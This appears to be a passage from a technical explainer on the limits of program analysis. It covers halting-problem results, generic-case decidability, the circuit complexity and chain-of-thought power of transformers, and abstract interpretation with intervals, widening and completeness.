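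Giving the network more time does not solve the problem if a computable function still limits that time. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) describes a 1968 result by Janis Barzdins. For any semi-decidable property, about log N bits are enough to describe the first N answers. But for some semi-decidable properties, any program that outputs these answers within a computable time limit must be at least cN bits long, where c is a positive constant that depends on the limit.

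A network's weights and the code that runs them together form such a program. In a language that embeds data densely, the table for halting contains the answers to Barzdins's property, just as it contains f. The number of bits in the weights must therefore grow in proportion to 2^n. This also applies to a model that writes a long chain of thought, if the chain's length has a computable limit.

### Nobody can label all the training data

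A network that contains the right table exists, but training has to find it, and training usually requires examples with known answers. Running a program gives the right label if the program halts, but no general method can identify all the programs that run forever. Labelling every program that exceeds a time limit as "runs forever" would train the network on wrong answers for slow programs that eventually halt.

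Mathematical proof is also limited here. *A Version of Ω for which ZFC can not Predict a Single Bit* (Solovay, 1999) restates Chaitin's theorem that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can determine only finitely many bits of Omega if everything it proves about arithmetic is true. Each bit follows from the answers to finitely many halting questions, so some programs must run forever even though ZFC cannot prove that they do. Stronger axioms may settle some of these cases, but someone has to decide whether to trust the new axioms.

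A developer who guessed the number of halting programs correctly also could not, in general, confirm the guess. If the guess is too low, one more program than expected will eventually halt, and the developer will see the error. If it is too high, the procedure will wait forever for another program to halt, and the developer cannot tell by watching that none will.

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied idealised networks that feed their outputs back into themselves and whose weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. In principle, the digits of a single weight could record whether each program halts, and the network could read off as many as required. This does not contradict Turing's theorem, because no algorithm can compute such a weight. Physical networks store each weight in a small number of bits, so they cannot use this method.

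### A language in which almost all programs are easy

A network might be right about nearly all programs without storing a huge table if hard programs are rare. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first appeared in 2006) proves that this is possible for one common type of Turing machine.

A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Its program is a table that specifies, for each internal state and each symbol, what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. In the version that Hamkins and Miasnikov use, the tape has a left end, and the computation stops if the head moves past it. They don't count this as halting, because the machine has not reached its halt state.

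The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most as many steps as there are states. It gives the right answer in the first two cases and no answer in the third. As the number of states grows, the share of machines it can classify approaches 100%.

The proof succeeds for a trivial reason. Almost all machines break down by falling off the left end of the tape before doing anything interesting, and the algorithm can classify those machines. In a large random table, the first steps nearly always lead to states the machine has not used before, so each move is like a fresh coin flip between left and right. A random walk that starts at the left end is certain to fall off eventually. Half of the machines fall off on the first step, and among machines with enough states, about 92% fall off within 100 steps.

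The proof does not work if the tape is infinite in both directions. For that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov could only point out that about 13.5% of large machines never halt because they have no instruction that leads to the halt state. They also warn that a similar result holds for C++ if texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, since almost all texts have such errors.

### How the language changes the answer

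Alexander Rybalov replied in 2007 with a stricter measure, requiring the share of unclassified machines to shrink exponentially fast. Astor notes in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) that the halting problem is undecidable under this measure for all Turing machine models.

Rybalov's proof uses the fact that adding unreachable states to a machine gives larger machines that behave the same way. Among machines with n states, these copies of a given m-state machine make up a share of about 1/(4n)^(2m), which shrinks as n grows, but not exponentially. A tester that fails on a machine built to contradict it must also fail on many of the copies. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, prove a version of Rice's theorem for this measure, so the result extends from halting to other properties of what programs compute.

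A small change in the rules for writing machines can also reverse the original result. In *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, Rybalov (2017) bans states with large numbers from the beginning of the table. The remaining machines can still compute everything Turing machines can, but no algorithm decides halting for almost all of them, whether the tape is infinite in one direction or both.

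Valmari calls such cases "an anomaly stealing the result" and invents a language, SpaciousC++, to illustrate them. A SpaciousC++ program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text is all spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Programmers could write anything in it that they can in C++, but a tester that only looks for the spaces would be right about almost all programs.

In some languages, a lookup table can also be enough to answer correctly for nearly all programs. If the machine ignores everything after the end of a program, most long texts consist of a short program followed by ignored characters. Valmari shows that for programs without input in such a language, a table of answers for the short programs can reduce the share of "I don't know" answers below any chosen positive level.

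A network that guesses may do much better than a tester that must never be wrong. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) constructs languages in which almost all programs halt, so always answering "halts" is almost always right. But in some of these languages, such a tester cannot give definite answers for any fixed positive share of the programs.

Astor avoids the dependence on the language by requiring an algorithm to work on almost all programs under every computable numbering of them. No non-trivial semantic property, including halting, is decidable on almost all programs by this standard.

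### How many errors are unavoidable?

Bienvenu and colleagues restrict the language instead. For any algorithm that tries to decide halting in an optimal language, even one that uses random numbers, there is a positive number that its error rate never falls below once programs are long enough.

The proof uses the incompressible count, which takes about n bits to describe. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about at most one program in a thousand. Its number of "halts" answers is then within 0.1% of the true count, and about n − 10 bits are enough to correct the difference. The other 10 or so bits must come from the algorithm's own description. In general, an algorithm with an error rate of 2^(−d) needs a description of at least about d bits.

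This limit is very weak for a neural network. A network with a trillion bytes of weights has 8 trillion bits, so the theorem would allow it an error rate of around 2^(−8 trillion). Other results may rule out such a low rate for a fast network.

Bienvenu and colleagues also show that a single minimum error rate applies to every algorithm. Each algorithm's error rate must be at least this high at infinitely many program lengths, but not necessarily at all of them. Their proof uses lengths whose binary digits begin with a description of the algorithm. For the same network, the shortest such length is around 2^(8 trillion) bits.

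Testers that must never be wrong face a stricter limit. Some languages have a computable translator from every other language that adds at most a constant number of bits to each program. In such a language, there is a fixed positive share of programs that every never-wrong tester must leave undecided, at a minimum, at every sufficiently large length. Algorithms that may guess can get below any chosen error rate at infinitely many lengths.

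Valmari proves similar results for C++. He assumes unlimited memory, lets the programs read any file as input, and excludes comments, because otherwise comments would make up most of the text of long programs. For every three-way tester, the share of hard instances stays above some positive number once the instances are large enough. The proof builds a program P that contains the tester:

1. P takes its input as a number x, which is a guess at how many halting instances of size n the tester fails to recognise. Here n is the combined size of P and its input.
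2. P uses the tester to count the halting instances that it does recognise, and adds x to get a guess at the total.
3. P runs all instances of size n in parallel and stops when that many have halted.

If x were right, P would stop only after every halting instance of size n had halted. But P with input x is itself one of these instances, and it cannot finish simulating its own run before it stops. So no value of x that fits in the space available for the input can be right, and the true number of unrecognised instances must be too large to write in that space.

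This guarantees a share of hard instances greater than 256^(−p−1), where p is the size of P in bytes. If P has 1,000 bytes, the guaranteed share is about 10^(−2411). If the tester is a large network, P must contain all its weights, so the guaranteed share is even smaller. The actual share could be much greater, but the proof does not show that it is.

Even the question of what percentage of programs halt has no general answer. In Valmari's C++ model, and in every optimal language, this percentage does not converge as the programs get longer.

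### What "most programs" means for code people write

All these results give equal weight to every text of a given length, but programmers do not write at random. They usually write loops they expect to finish, reuse familiar patterns, and discard programs that fail obvious tests. A result about almost all random programs therefore does not transfer to their code, whether the result is that hard cases are rare or that they are common.

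Hard cases can be very rare in practice. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It takes exponential time on some inputs, but people use it hundreds of times a day and it almost always finishes quickly. Hard programs could be similarly rare, although the Collatz loop shows that even a short, natural program can be hard to analyze.

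One can still estimate a network's error rate on a particular source of programs, such as the changes developers submit to certain projects in one year, by checking the network's answers on a random sample from that source. The estimate may not hold for another source, particularly if someone writes programs to fool the network. It also covers only programs whose right answers someone can establish, and leaving out the others can make the network look more reliable than it is.

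## What can a transformer compute about a program?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass takes the same number of consecutive steps for a ten-line program as for a ten-thousand-line one. Each step can process the whole text in parallel. This is enough to match brackets, but probably not to find the value of a variable after thousands of assignments that each depend on the one before. A chain of thought gives the model more steps and removes this limit, but halting remains undecidable.

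### One pass is a shallow computation

Gates in a circuit can work in parallel unless one depends on another's output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no questions that constant-depth circuits of a certain kind can answer. Each input length n has its own circuit. The number of gates may grow polynomially with n, but the depth must stay below the same limit for every n. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", and all except "not" can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth.

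Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of layers is constant and that each number inside the network has at most about log n bits, just enough to write down a position in a text of n tokens. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit. The main difficulty is attention, which combines information from different tokens by averaging up to n vectors, but majority gates can compute such averages. Because the number of layers is constant, the stacked circuits still have constant depth.

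Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single algorithm with very little memory can write out the circuit for any n. Without this condition, called uniformity, TC⁰ would include some undecidable problems, because the circuits could have built-in answers that no algorithm can compute.

Real networks use 16 or 32 bits per number no matter how long the text is, so the assumption about precision is generous. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that with a constant number of bits per number, one pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates.

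These theorems describe what happens as n grows, so they don't rule out a particular transformer solving a hard problem for every program up to some length.

Harder questions about programs belong to larger classes, each of which contains the ones before it:

- NC¹: circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows in proportion to log n
- L: algorithms whose memory grows in proportion to log n, enough to store a few positions in the input
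- NL: the same, except that the algorithm may guess, and the answer is "yes" if some series of guesses leads to "yes"
- P: algorithms whose running time grows polynomially
- PSPACE: algorithms whose memory grows polynomially

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates easily into it. If a transformer could solve an NL-complete problem in one pass, NL would equal TC⁰.

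Most computer scientists believe that all these classes differ, but they have proved very few of the differences. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), AC⁰ is known to be smaller than TC⁰, but TC⁰ might equal P. Most claims that a transformer cannot solve a problem in one pass therefore rest on a conjecture. PSPACE is an exception, because it is known to be larger than L, which contains uniform TC⁰.

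### Program questions by computational cost

| Question | Class | One pass | Depth growing with log n | Polynomially long chain of thought | Unbounded chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which brackets match? Which declaration does a name refer to? | TC⁰ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Do the types match, if nesting and type inference are shallow? | TC⁰ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In what order are five values after a series of swaps? | NC¹-complete | no* | yes | yes | yes |
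| Can one line lead to another in the control-flow graph? | NL-complete | no* | yes | yes | yes |
| What does loop-free code compute with any number of one-bit variables? | P-complete | no* | no* | yes | yes |
| Can a program with loops and a fixed set of one-bit variables reach a given line? | PSPACE-complete | no | no | no* | yes |
| Does a program with unlimited memory halt? | undecidable | no | no | no | only confirms "yes" |

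An asterisk marks an answer that relies on the assumption that two complexity classes differ. A "yes" for one pass applies to transformers whose hidden states can get longer as n grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such transformers can compute everything in TC⁰ with constant depth.

A transformer can match brackets easily because it can handle every position at once. The nesting depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to that position. Each closing bracket matches the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same depth. Looking up a name is similar, since the name refers to its nearest earlier declaration in an enclosing block.

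The code for the five values has no loops or branches, and every line swaps the contents of two variables. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) compares the task to following a ball through a shuffle. A 1989 theorem by David Barrington implies that tracking five objects is NC¹-complete, while tracking four is in TC⁰. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tests models that predict a program's state as it runs, using Python programs that reassign all their variables on every line.

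Loop-free code is harder to analyze when it can combine values. If every line has the form "set x to not (y and z)", the program is a circuit written out as text, and evaluating circuits is P-complete. Loops make the problem harder still. A program with 100 one-bit variables can pass through 2^100 combinations of values before it reaches the line in question, even if its text fits on a page.

### A transformer that does part of a compiler's work

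A compiler translates a program into machine code, and it begins by analysing the program's structure. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, proved that fairly small transformers can do three parts of this analysis. They designed a small C-like language, Mini-Husky, for the proof. The three tasks are:

- building the syntax tree, which shows how smaller expressions combine into larger ones
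- finding the declaration that each name refers to, and reporting names that have none
- finding type errors, such as passing a decimal number to a function that expects a whole number

The proof assumes what Zhai and colleagues call the clean code principle, that well-written code has little nesting. In their theorems, the syntax tree has depth less than D, and the compiler needs at most H rounds to infer the types the programmer left out. They expect D and H to be small even when the program's length L is large.

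The transformer builds the tree from the bottom up. For the expression f(g(1), 2), it first creates nodes for 1 and 2, then for g(1), and then for the whole expression. Each round creates all the nodes at one level in parallel and takes a constant number of layers. To look up names, the transformer works out which blocks enclose each name and declaration, then uses attention in one more layer to match names to declarations. To check types, it compares each expression's actual type with the expected one, and Mini-Husky requires the two to be identical.

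For the first two tasks, the number of layers and the width must grow in proportion to log L + D, and for type analysis, in proportion to log L + D + H. Doubling the length of a program therefore adds only a constant to the number of layers and to the width. Zhai and colleagues describe the number of parameters as growing logarithmically, but the parameters in a layer grow with the square of the width, so the total is closer to the cube of log L + D + H, which is still much smaller than L.

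Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. Zhai and colleagues proved that the state size needed for type analysis grows in proportion to L, even in clean code. A later line might call any function declared so far, so the state has to record the argument types of all of them. A transformer can look back at the declaration instead, but it keeps a vector for every token, so its total memory also grows with L.

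Zhai and colleagues generated random programs in which functions call earlier functions, sometimes with arguments of the wrong type. They trained transformers and recurrent networks of various sizes to predict the expected types. The transformers did better than the recurrent networks as both got larger. The main comparison used accuracy on the training programs, which indicates what the networks can express rather than how well they handle new code.

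The paper's title claims more than the theorems prove, since they don't cover generating or optimising machine code. Type analysis can also be much harder in other languages. Many functional languages infer missing types by unification, which is P-complete. Passing a type check is also weak evidence that a program is correct. In the running example, adding 3 instead of 2 makes the assertion false but causes no type error.

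### Finding a path by doubling

A control-flow graph has an arrow from each line of a program to every line that could come next. In the running example, line 2 is the loop test. It has one arrow to line 3, the loop body, and another to line 4, the assertion. Line 3 has an arrow back to line 2. Compilers use such graphs to find lines that no path leads to. The graph treats every branch as possible, so it can contain paths that no execution takes.

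In a language with "goto", a control-flow graph can have almost any shape, and deciding whether a path exists is NL-complete. Following the arrows one at a time can take as many steps as there are lines. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that needs far fewer:

1. Mark each pair of lines (i, j) if i and j are the same line or an arrow leads from i to j.
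2. For all lines i, k and j in parallel, check whether (i, k) and (k, j) are both marked.
3. Mark (i, j) if the check succeeded for at least one k.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the marks cover the longest possible path.

Each round doubles the length of the paths that the marks cover. If nine lines run in sequence, line 9 is eight arrows from line 1. The first round marks (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) and (7, 9), among others. The second marks (1, 5) and (5, 9), and the third marks (1, 9). Ten rounds are enough for a program of 1,000 lines.

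Each round takes two layers, and the rest of the construction takes 18. A transformer with 32 layers is therefore deep enough to handle 128 lines, and one with 80 layers is deep enough to handle 2.1 billion. But the construction also uses one extra token for every combination of i, k and j, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 lines and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion lines.

Greater width cannot replace depth here, unless TC⁰ equals NL. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of constant depth stays within TC⁰ as long as its width grows only polynomially. They also trained transformers to combine long series of permutations of five objects, which is similar to tracking swaps. Models needed about five more layers to double the length they could handle with at least 95% accuracy, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations.

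### What chain of thought adds

In a chain of thought, each pass through the layers can use what earlier passes wrote. Li and colleagues proved that T tokens of reasoning are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the value of one gate with each token. For loop-free code with one-bit variables, this means writing each variable's new value after each line.

How long the chain must be depends on the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a chain proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can track swaps among five variables. With polynomially long chains, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. A chain that grows only logarithmically with input length adds almost nothing, and later work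 proved that the model stays within TC⁰.

In the proof for P, the model simulates a Turing machine, using one token for each step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved, because the model can't rewrite earlier tokens to update a tape. To find the symbol under the head, the model adds up all the moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote at that time. The proof uses idealised attention and a slightly modified architecture.

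He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested how much small transformers depend on the chain of intermediate results they write down. The task was to combine up to 128 permutations from a set of 60, so guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Four-layer models that wrote down every intermediate result were always right, but their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing. Without a chain, two-layer models could combine about 8 permutations, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110.

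They also gave the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time for 4 permutations and 29% of the time for 8. Without a chain of thought, it was right at most 3% of the time.

Sampling many short answers doesn't make up for the lack of a long chain of thought. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) considered the problem of deciding which of two points in a graph is connected to a third. One chain of polynomial length can solve it, but if L is not contained in TC⁰, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin flip on large graphs. A user who asks a model for a hundred quick verdicts on a program and takes the majority may get a more consistent answer, but the vote adds almost no depth to the computation.

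With no limit on the length of their chain of thought, transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any Turing machine, as several papers in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey prove. Such a model can confirm that a program halts by running it step by step, but if the program never halts, the chain never ends. The model could recognise many endless loops by reasoning about the program instead, but its weights and the procedure that extends the chain still form an algorithm, so by Turing's proof it can't correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

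### What the weights could express and what training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected. The training graphs had 20 points and randomly placed links. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten points.

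The models had enough layers for this task. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can find all connections in graphs where connected points are at most 3^L links apart. With two layers, the limit is nine links, which is the full length of the chains. But the trained models relied partly on a shortcut, predicting that two points were connected if both had many links. This shortcut usually gives the right answer in random graphs.

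The training data had encouraged the shortcut. Some of the random graphs contained connected points more than nine links apart. A two-layer model cannot follow that many links, so it could only get these points right by guessing from the number of links. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs from the training data, the models learned to follow links and also handled the separate chains. Data that was too easy caused failures too. One-layer models can follow up to three links, but those that never saw points more than two links apart in training failed on chains with three links.

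Similarly, a model trained to find unreachable lines of code might learn what dead code usually looks like instead of following the control-flow graph. Applying the same remedy requires knowing which examples are within the model's capacity, which is much harder to work out for program correctness than for paths in a graph.

He and colleagues found another gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. They also tested a different set of 60 operations, for which a shallow circuit can always compute the combined result. Models without a chain of thought were right only 25% of the time on series of 128 operations, because training had not found that circuit.

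Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that idealised gradient training on carefully chosen examples teaches a transformer a depth-first search algorithm that works on graphs it has never seen. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then goes back to the last point with an untried branch. The model writes each point it visits as a token, so the search is its chain of thought. The learned algorithm needs only two layers. The first copies the start of each arrow in the graph to the token for its end, and the second uses these pairs to find an unvisited point that the current one leads to.

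Even a correctly learned method can fail on inputs that the tests miss. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines small transformers that researchers can convert into readable programs. One of them correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol, but 7 was not among the answers it could output. No input in the sampled test set exposed the error, but a formal verifier, which searches for inputs that violate the specification, found one that did.

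## How does static analysis give guarantees despite undecidability?

A static analyser can guarantee that it misses no errors of a certain kind in any program, as long as it is allowed to answer "maybe". Rice's theorem rules out an analyser that always gives a correct yes-or-no answer, but not one whose only mistakes are false alarms. The main theory for building such analysers is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. An abstract interpreter runs a program on descriptions of sets of values, such as "between 0 and 101", so one run of the analyser covers every run of the program.

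### Descriptions instead of values

A concrete state records the actual value of every variable at some point in a run. The running example sets i to 0 and adds 2 for as long as i is below 100. At the loop head, where the program tests whether to make another pass, i takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. A value can get there from the first line or from a pass through the loop, so the set S of these values satisfies an equation:

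S = {0} ∪ {s + 2 : s is in S and s < 100}

A solution of this equation is a fixed point, because applying the right-hand side to it gives the same set back. The equation can have several solutions. For example, the even numbers from 0 to 100 together with all odd numbers up to 101 are also a solution. The smallest solution contains exactly the values that occur in real runs. No algorithm can compute this set for every program, since such an algorithm could decide whether any given assertion can fail.

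Abstract interpretation replaces the sets with simpler descriptions that a computer can always handle. It has four ingredients:

- The abstract domain is the collection of available descriptions. In the interval domain, each description is a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite. There is also an empty interval for points that no run reaches.
- Concretisation, written γ, turns a description into the set of values it allows, so γ([0, 3]) = {0, 1, 2, 3}.
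- Abstraction, written α, turns a set into the most precise description that covers it, so α({0, 2, 100}) = [0, 100].
- Transfer functions work out what each command does to a description. "Add 2" turns [a, b] into [a + 2, b + 2].

The domain also needs an order. Miné's *Abstract Interpretation II* defines [a, b] ⊑ [c, d] to mean that a ≥ c and b ≤ d, so the interval on the left is at least as precise. When two paths through a program meet, the analyser joins their intervals by taking the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound. This can add values that neither path produces. For example, joining [0, 0] and [10, 10] gives [0, 10].

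### The running example with intervals

With intervals, the equation for the loop head becomes

X = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ [−∞, 99]) + 2)

where ⊔ joins two intervals and ⊓ keeps their overlap. The overlap with [−∞, 99] represents the test "i is below 100". The analyser starts with [0, 0] and applies the right-hand side until nothing changes.

| Round | Interval for i at the loop head |
|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] |
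| 2 | [0, 2] |
| 3 | [0, 4] |
| ... | ... |
| 51 | [0, 100] |
| 52 | [0, 101] |
| 53 | [0, 101] |

The number 101 appears because the interval [0, 100] includes 99, which passes the test and becomes 101 when 2 is added. No run produces 99, but an interval cannot express that i is always even.

The loop ends when i is at least 100, so on exit the analyser computes the interval [100, 101] for i. It cannot rule out 101, so it raises a false alarm that the assertion "i equals 100" may fail.

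If the loop adds 3 instead of 2, the analyser finds [0, 102] at the loop head and [100, 102] on exit. It gives the same warning as before, so a user can't tell the two programs apart from the warnings alone. The warning is correct for this program, because i ends at 102.

### Widening makes the analysis stop

The analysis needed 53 rounds for a loop that makes 50 passes, so analyzing a loop that counts to a billion would take far too long. Some intervals never stop growing. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives an example that adds a second counter B to a loop that counts A from 0 to 100. Both go up by 1 on each pass, but only A appears in the loop test. The interval for B grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and so on, although B never exceeds 100 in a real run.

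Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that he and Radhia Cousot tried several remedies before they thought to "push unstable bounds to infinity", which they called widening. In the running example, the upper bound grows from 0 to 2 between the first two rounds, so widening replaces [0, 2] with [0, +∞]. Another round gives [0, 101], which lies inside [0, +∞], so the analyser can stop. Widening can push each bound to infinity only once, and a program has finitely many variables and loops, so the analysis always ends.

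Widening loses information. From [0, +∞] at the loop head, the analyser can conclude only that i is in [100, +∞] on exit. It can recover some of the lost information by running a few more rounds after the interval stabilises. If an interval contains every value i can actually take at the loop head, the result of the next round does too. The analyser can therefore safely replace [0, +∞] with [0, 101]. These improvements can also go on for a long time, so the Cousots invented a second operation, narrowing, to stop them early.

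### One proof covers every program

Soundness means that the analyser's description always covers what really happens. For a command f and its transfer function f♯, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026), in *Elusive but Coverable*, give the condition in a form that amounts to the following, for every set of values S:

α(f(S)) ⊑ f♯(α(S))

On the left, we run the command on the real values and then describe the results. On the right, we describe the values first and then apply the transfer function. The description on the right may be less precise, but it must cover everything on the left.

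The condition carries over from single commands to whole programs. Suppose f runs first and g second, and both transfer functions are sound. Then

α(g(f(S))) ⊑ g♯(α(f(S))) ⊑ g♯(f♯(α(S)))

The first step uses the soundness of g♯. The second uses the soundness of f♯ and the fact that g♯ never gives a more precise result for a less precise description. For a loop, we argue by induction on the number of passes. The final description covers the values before the first pass, and because it is stable, any pass that starts with values it covers also ends with values it covers.

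Every program in a programming language combines a limited number of command types, so the designers of an analyser check the condition once for each type. The guarantee then holds for every program in the language without a new proof. This depends on the analyser's code having no bugs that matter and on its designers having understood the language correctly.

Such proofs were new in the 1970s. Cousot reports that he and Radhia Cousot found errors in earlier published analyses, including a wrong rule for the signs of numbers. When they presented their method at a conference, a listener tried to find a case where it would not terminate. The session chair, Peter Naur, stopped him, saying "there is a proof, which means you cannot find a counter-example".

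### Precision depends on the domain and on the code

Adding parity removes the false alarm in the running example. In the parity domain, a number is even, odd or unknown. The variable i starts at 0, which is even, and adding 2 keeps it even. Parity alone doesn't limit the size of i, but the only even number in [100, 101] is 100, so an analyser that uses both domains proves the assertion.

Each domain can also refine the other during the analysis. The loop test leaves the interval [0, 99], and since i is even, the analyser can tighten this to [0, 98]. Adding 2 makes the upper bound 100, so the interval at the loop head is [0, 100], which has the right bounds. Real tools usually combine several simple domains in this way, as Cousot (2015) notes, because a single complex domain is harder to design.

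Parity does not help with the loop that adds 3, but the more general congruence domain can record that i is always a multiple of 3. The only multiple of 3 in [100, 102] is 102, so the analyser can show that the assertion fails whenever execution reaches it. If the loop instead adds 3 while i is not 100, it can end only when i equals 100, which is not a multiple of 3. The analyser then finds that no run reaches the assertion, so the loop never ends.

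Tracking relations between variables requires richer domains. Miné analyses a version of Hoare's division program, which subtracts B from a remainder R as long as R is at least B. R never becomes negative, but a domain that records only signs cannot show this, because subtracting one nonnegative number from another can give a result of any sign. A domain of linear inequalities can record R ≥ B inside the loop, so R − B ≥ 0. These inequalities describe polyhedra, which take much more time to compute with than intervals.

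The result also depends on how the code is written. Suppose the running example tests "i is not 100" instead of "i is below 100", which doesn't change the program's behavior. The interval at the loop head is now [0, +∞], which is less precise than [0, 101]. But the loop can end only when i equals 100, so the exit interval is [100, 100], and the analysis can prove the assertion using intervals alone, without the earlier false alarm.

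Carpenter and Giacobazzi cite David Monniaux's observation that widening can miss an invariant even if the domain can express it, and that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a program can alter the outcome. This can make analysers frustrating to use, because a programmer may see a new warning after an edit that introduced no error.

### When an analysis loses nothing

An analysis is complete for a command f if the soundness condition holds with equality:

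α(f(S)) = f♯(α(S))

The description is then as precise as the domain allows. Global completeness requires the equation to hold for every set S, while local completeness requires it only for particular sets. If every step of an analysis is complete for the values that actually occur, and widening loses no precision, the analysis raises no false alarms about assertions that the domain can express.

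In the running example, the equation fails at the loop test. The real set at the loop head is S = {0, 2, ..., 100}. The test "i is below 100" leaves {0, 2, ..., 98}, whose description is [0, 98], but the analyser applies the test to [0, 100] and gets [0, 99]. If the loop added 1 instead of 2, S would contain every whole number from 0 to 100, and applying the test to either S or [0, 100] would give [0, 99]. The test is therefore locally complete only for the loop that adds 1, while "add 2" loses nothing on either set.

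Carpenter and Giacobazzi proved in July 2026 that, for a given non-trivial domain and set of inputs, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that an analysis handles without loss. Their result concerns the best possible description of what a program does as a whole, so it doesn't depend on how well the analyser is built or how the code is written.

Their example uses intervals, which describe the inputs 0 and 10 as [0, 10]. A program returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on every other input. It never returns anything on 0 or 10, but [0, 10] includes 7, so the analysis has to allow for the result 100. The analysis loses information even though the program is very simple.

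A small change to this program turns the question into the halting problem:

1. Take any program A with an input x. Write a new program that, on input 7, runs A on x and returns 100 if A halts. On every other input it runs forever.
2. If A halts on x, the new program behaves like the example above, and the analysis loses information. If A never halts, the new program never returns anything, so there is nothing to lose.
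3. An algorithm that listed all lossless programs would therefore confirm that A never halts, for every A that doesn't. No such algorithm exists.

The programs on which the analysis does lose information cannot be listed either. In this proof, the new program returns 100 immediately on input 7, and on all other inputs it returns 100 after A has halted. The analysis then loses information exactly when A never halts. Both results require a set of inputs that the domain cannot describe exactly. If the domain can describe the set exactly, α adds no inputs, and every program passes the test. The second result also requires the set to contain at least one input.

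However, for domains such as intervals, Carpenter and Giacobazzi show how to list lossless programs that together compute every function any lossless program can compute. To make the list, they edit every possible program. For inputs within the description, such as 7, the edited program does not return its result until the real inputs have produced results whose description covers that result. In the example, the real inputs never produce anything, so the edited program never returns the 100. It runs forever on every input, and the analysis loses nothing.

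A program that was already lossless computes the same function after the edit. The edit may change the behaviour of other programs, so a proof about the edited version does not verify the original. Carpenter and Giacobazzi suggest the method could lead to ways of repairing code so that analysers can handle it more precisely.

A lossless program can still trigger false alarms if the analyser works through it line by line. The running example always ends with i = 100, whatever i was before, so as a whole it is lossless for intervals. The false alarm comes from the loop test in the middle. The analyser can avoid it only if each intermediate step is locally complete.

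### Checking a fact is easier than finding it

An analyser must find a fact about the program, such as "i is in [100, 101]". A verifier receives the fact along with the program and only has to check it. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) makes this difference precise. In its definitions, both always halt, and the verifier answers either "true" or "don't know".

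Any analyser can serve as a verifier. To check whether i is below 200 on exit, one runs the analyser and sees whether its result, [100, 101], implies this. A verifier can also serve as an analyser if the domain has finitely many descriptions. One runs the verifier on each description and returns the most precise one it confirms. This requires the verifier to be reasonably consistent. For example, if it confirms two facts separately and the domain can express their combination, it must also confirm the combination.

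Converting a verifier into an equally powerful analyser can fail when there are infinitely many descriptions. Cousot and colleagues use a domain with the descriptions "halts on input 0 within n steps", for every number n, and "no information". A verifier for this domain is easy to build, because it only has to run the program on input 0 for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the smallest n for which the description is true, or "no information" if there is none, and so it would decide the halting problem.

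The theorem in the paper is worded as if it applied to every infinite domain, which is too strong. For instance, if a domain has infinitely many descriptions that all mean "no information", an analyser can return any one of them. The proof shows only that no conversion method works for all infinite domains.

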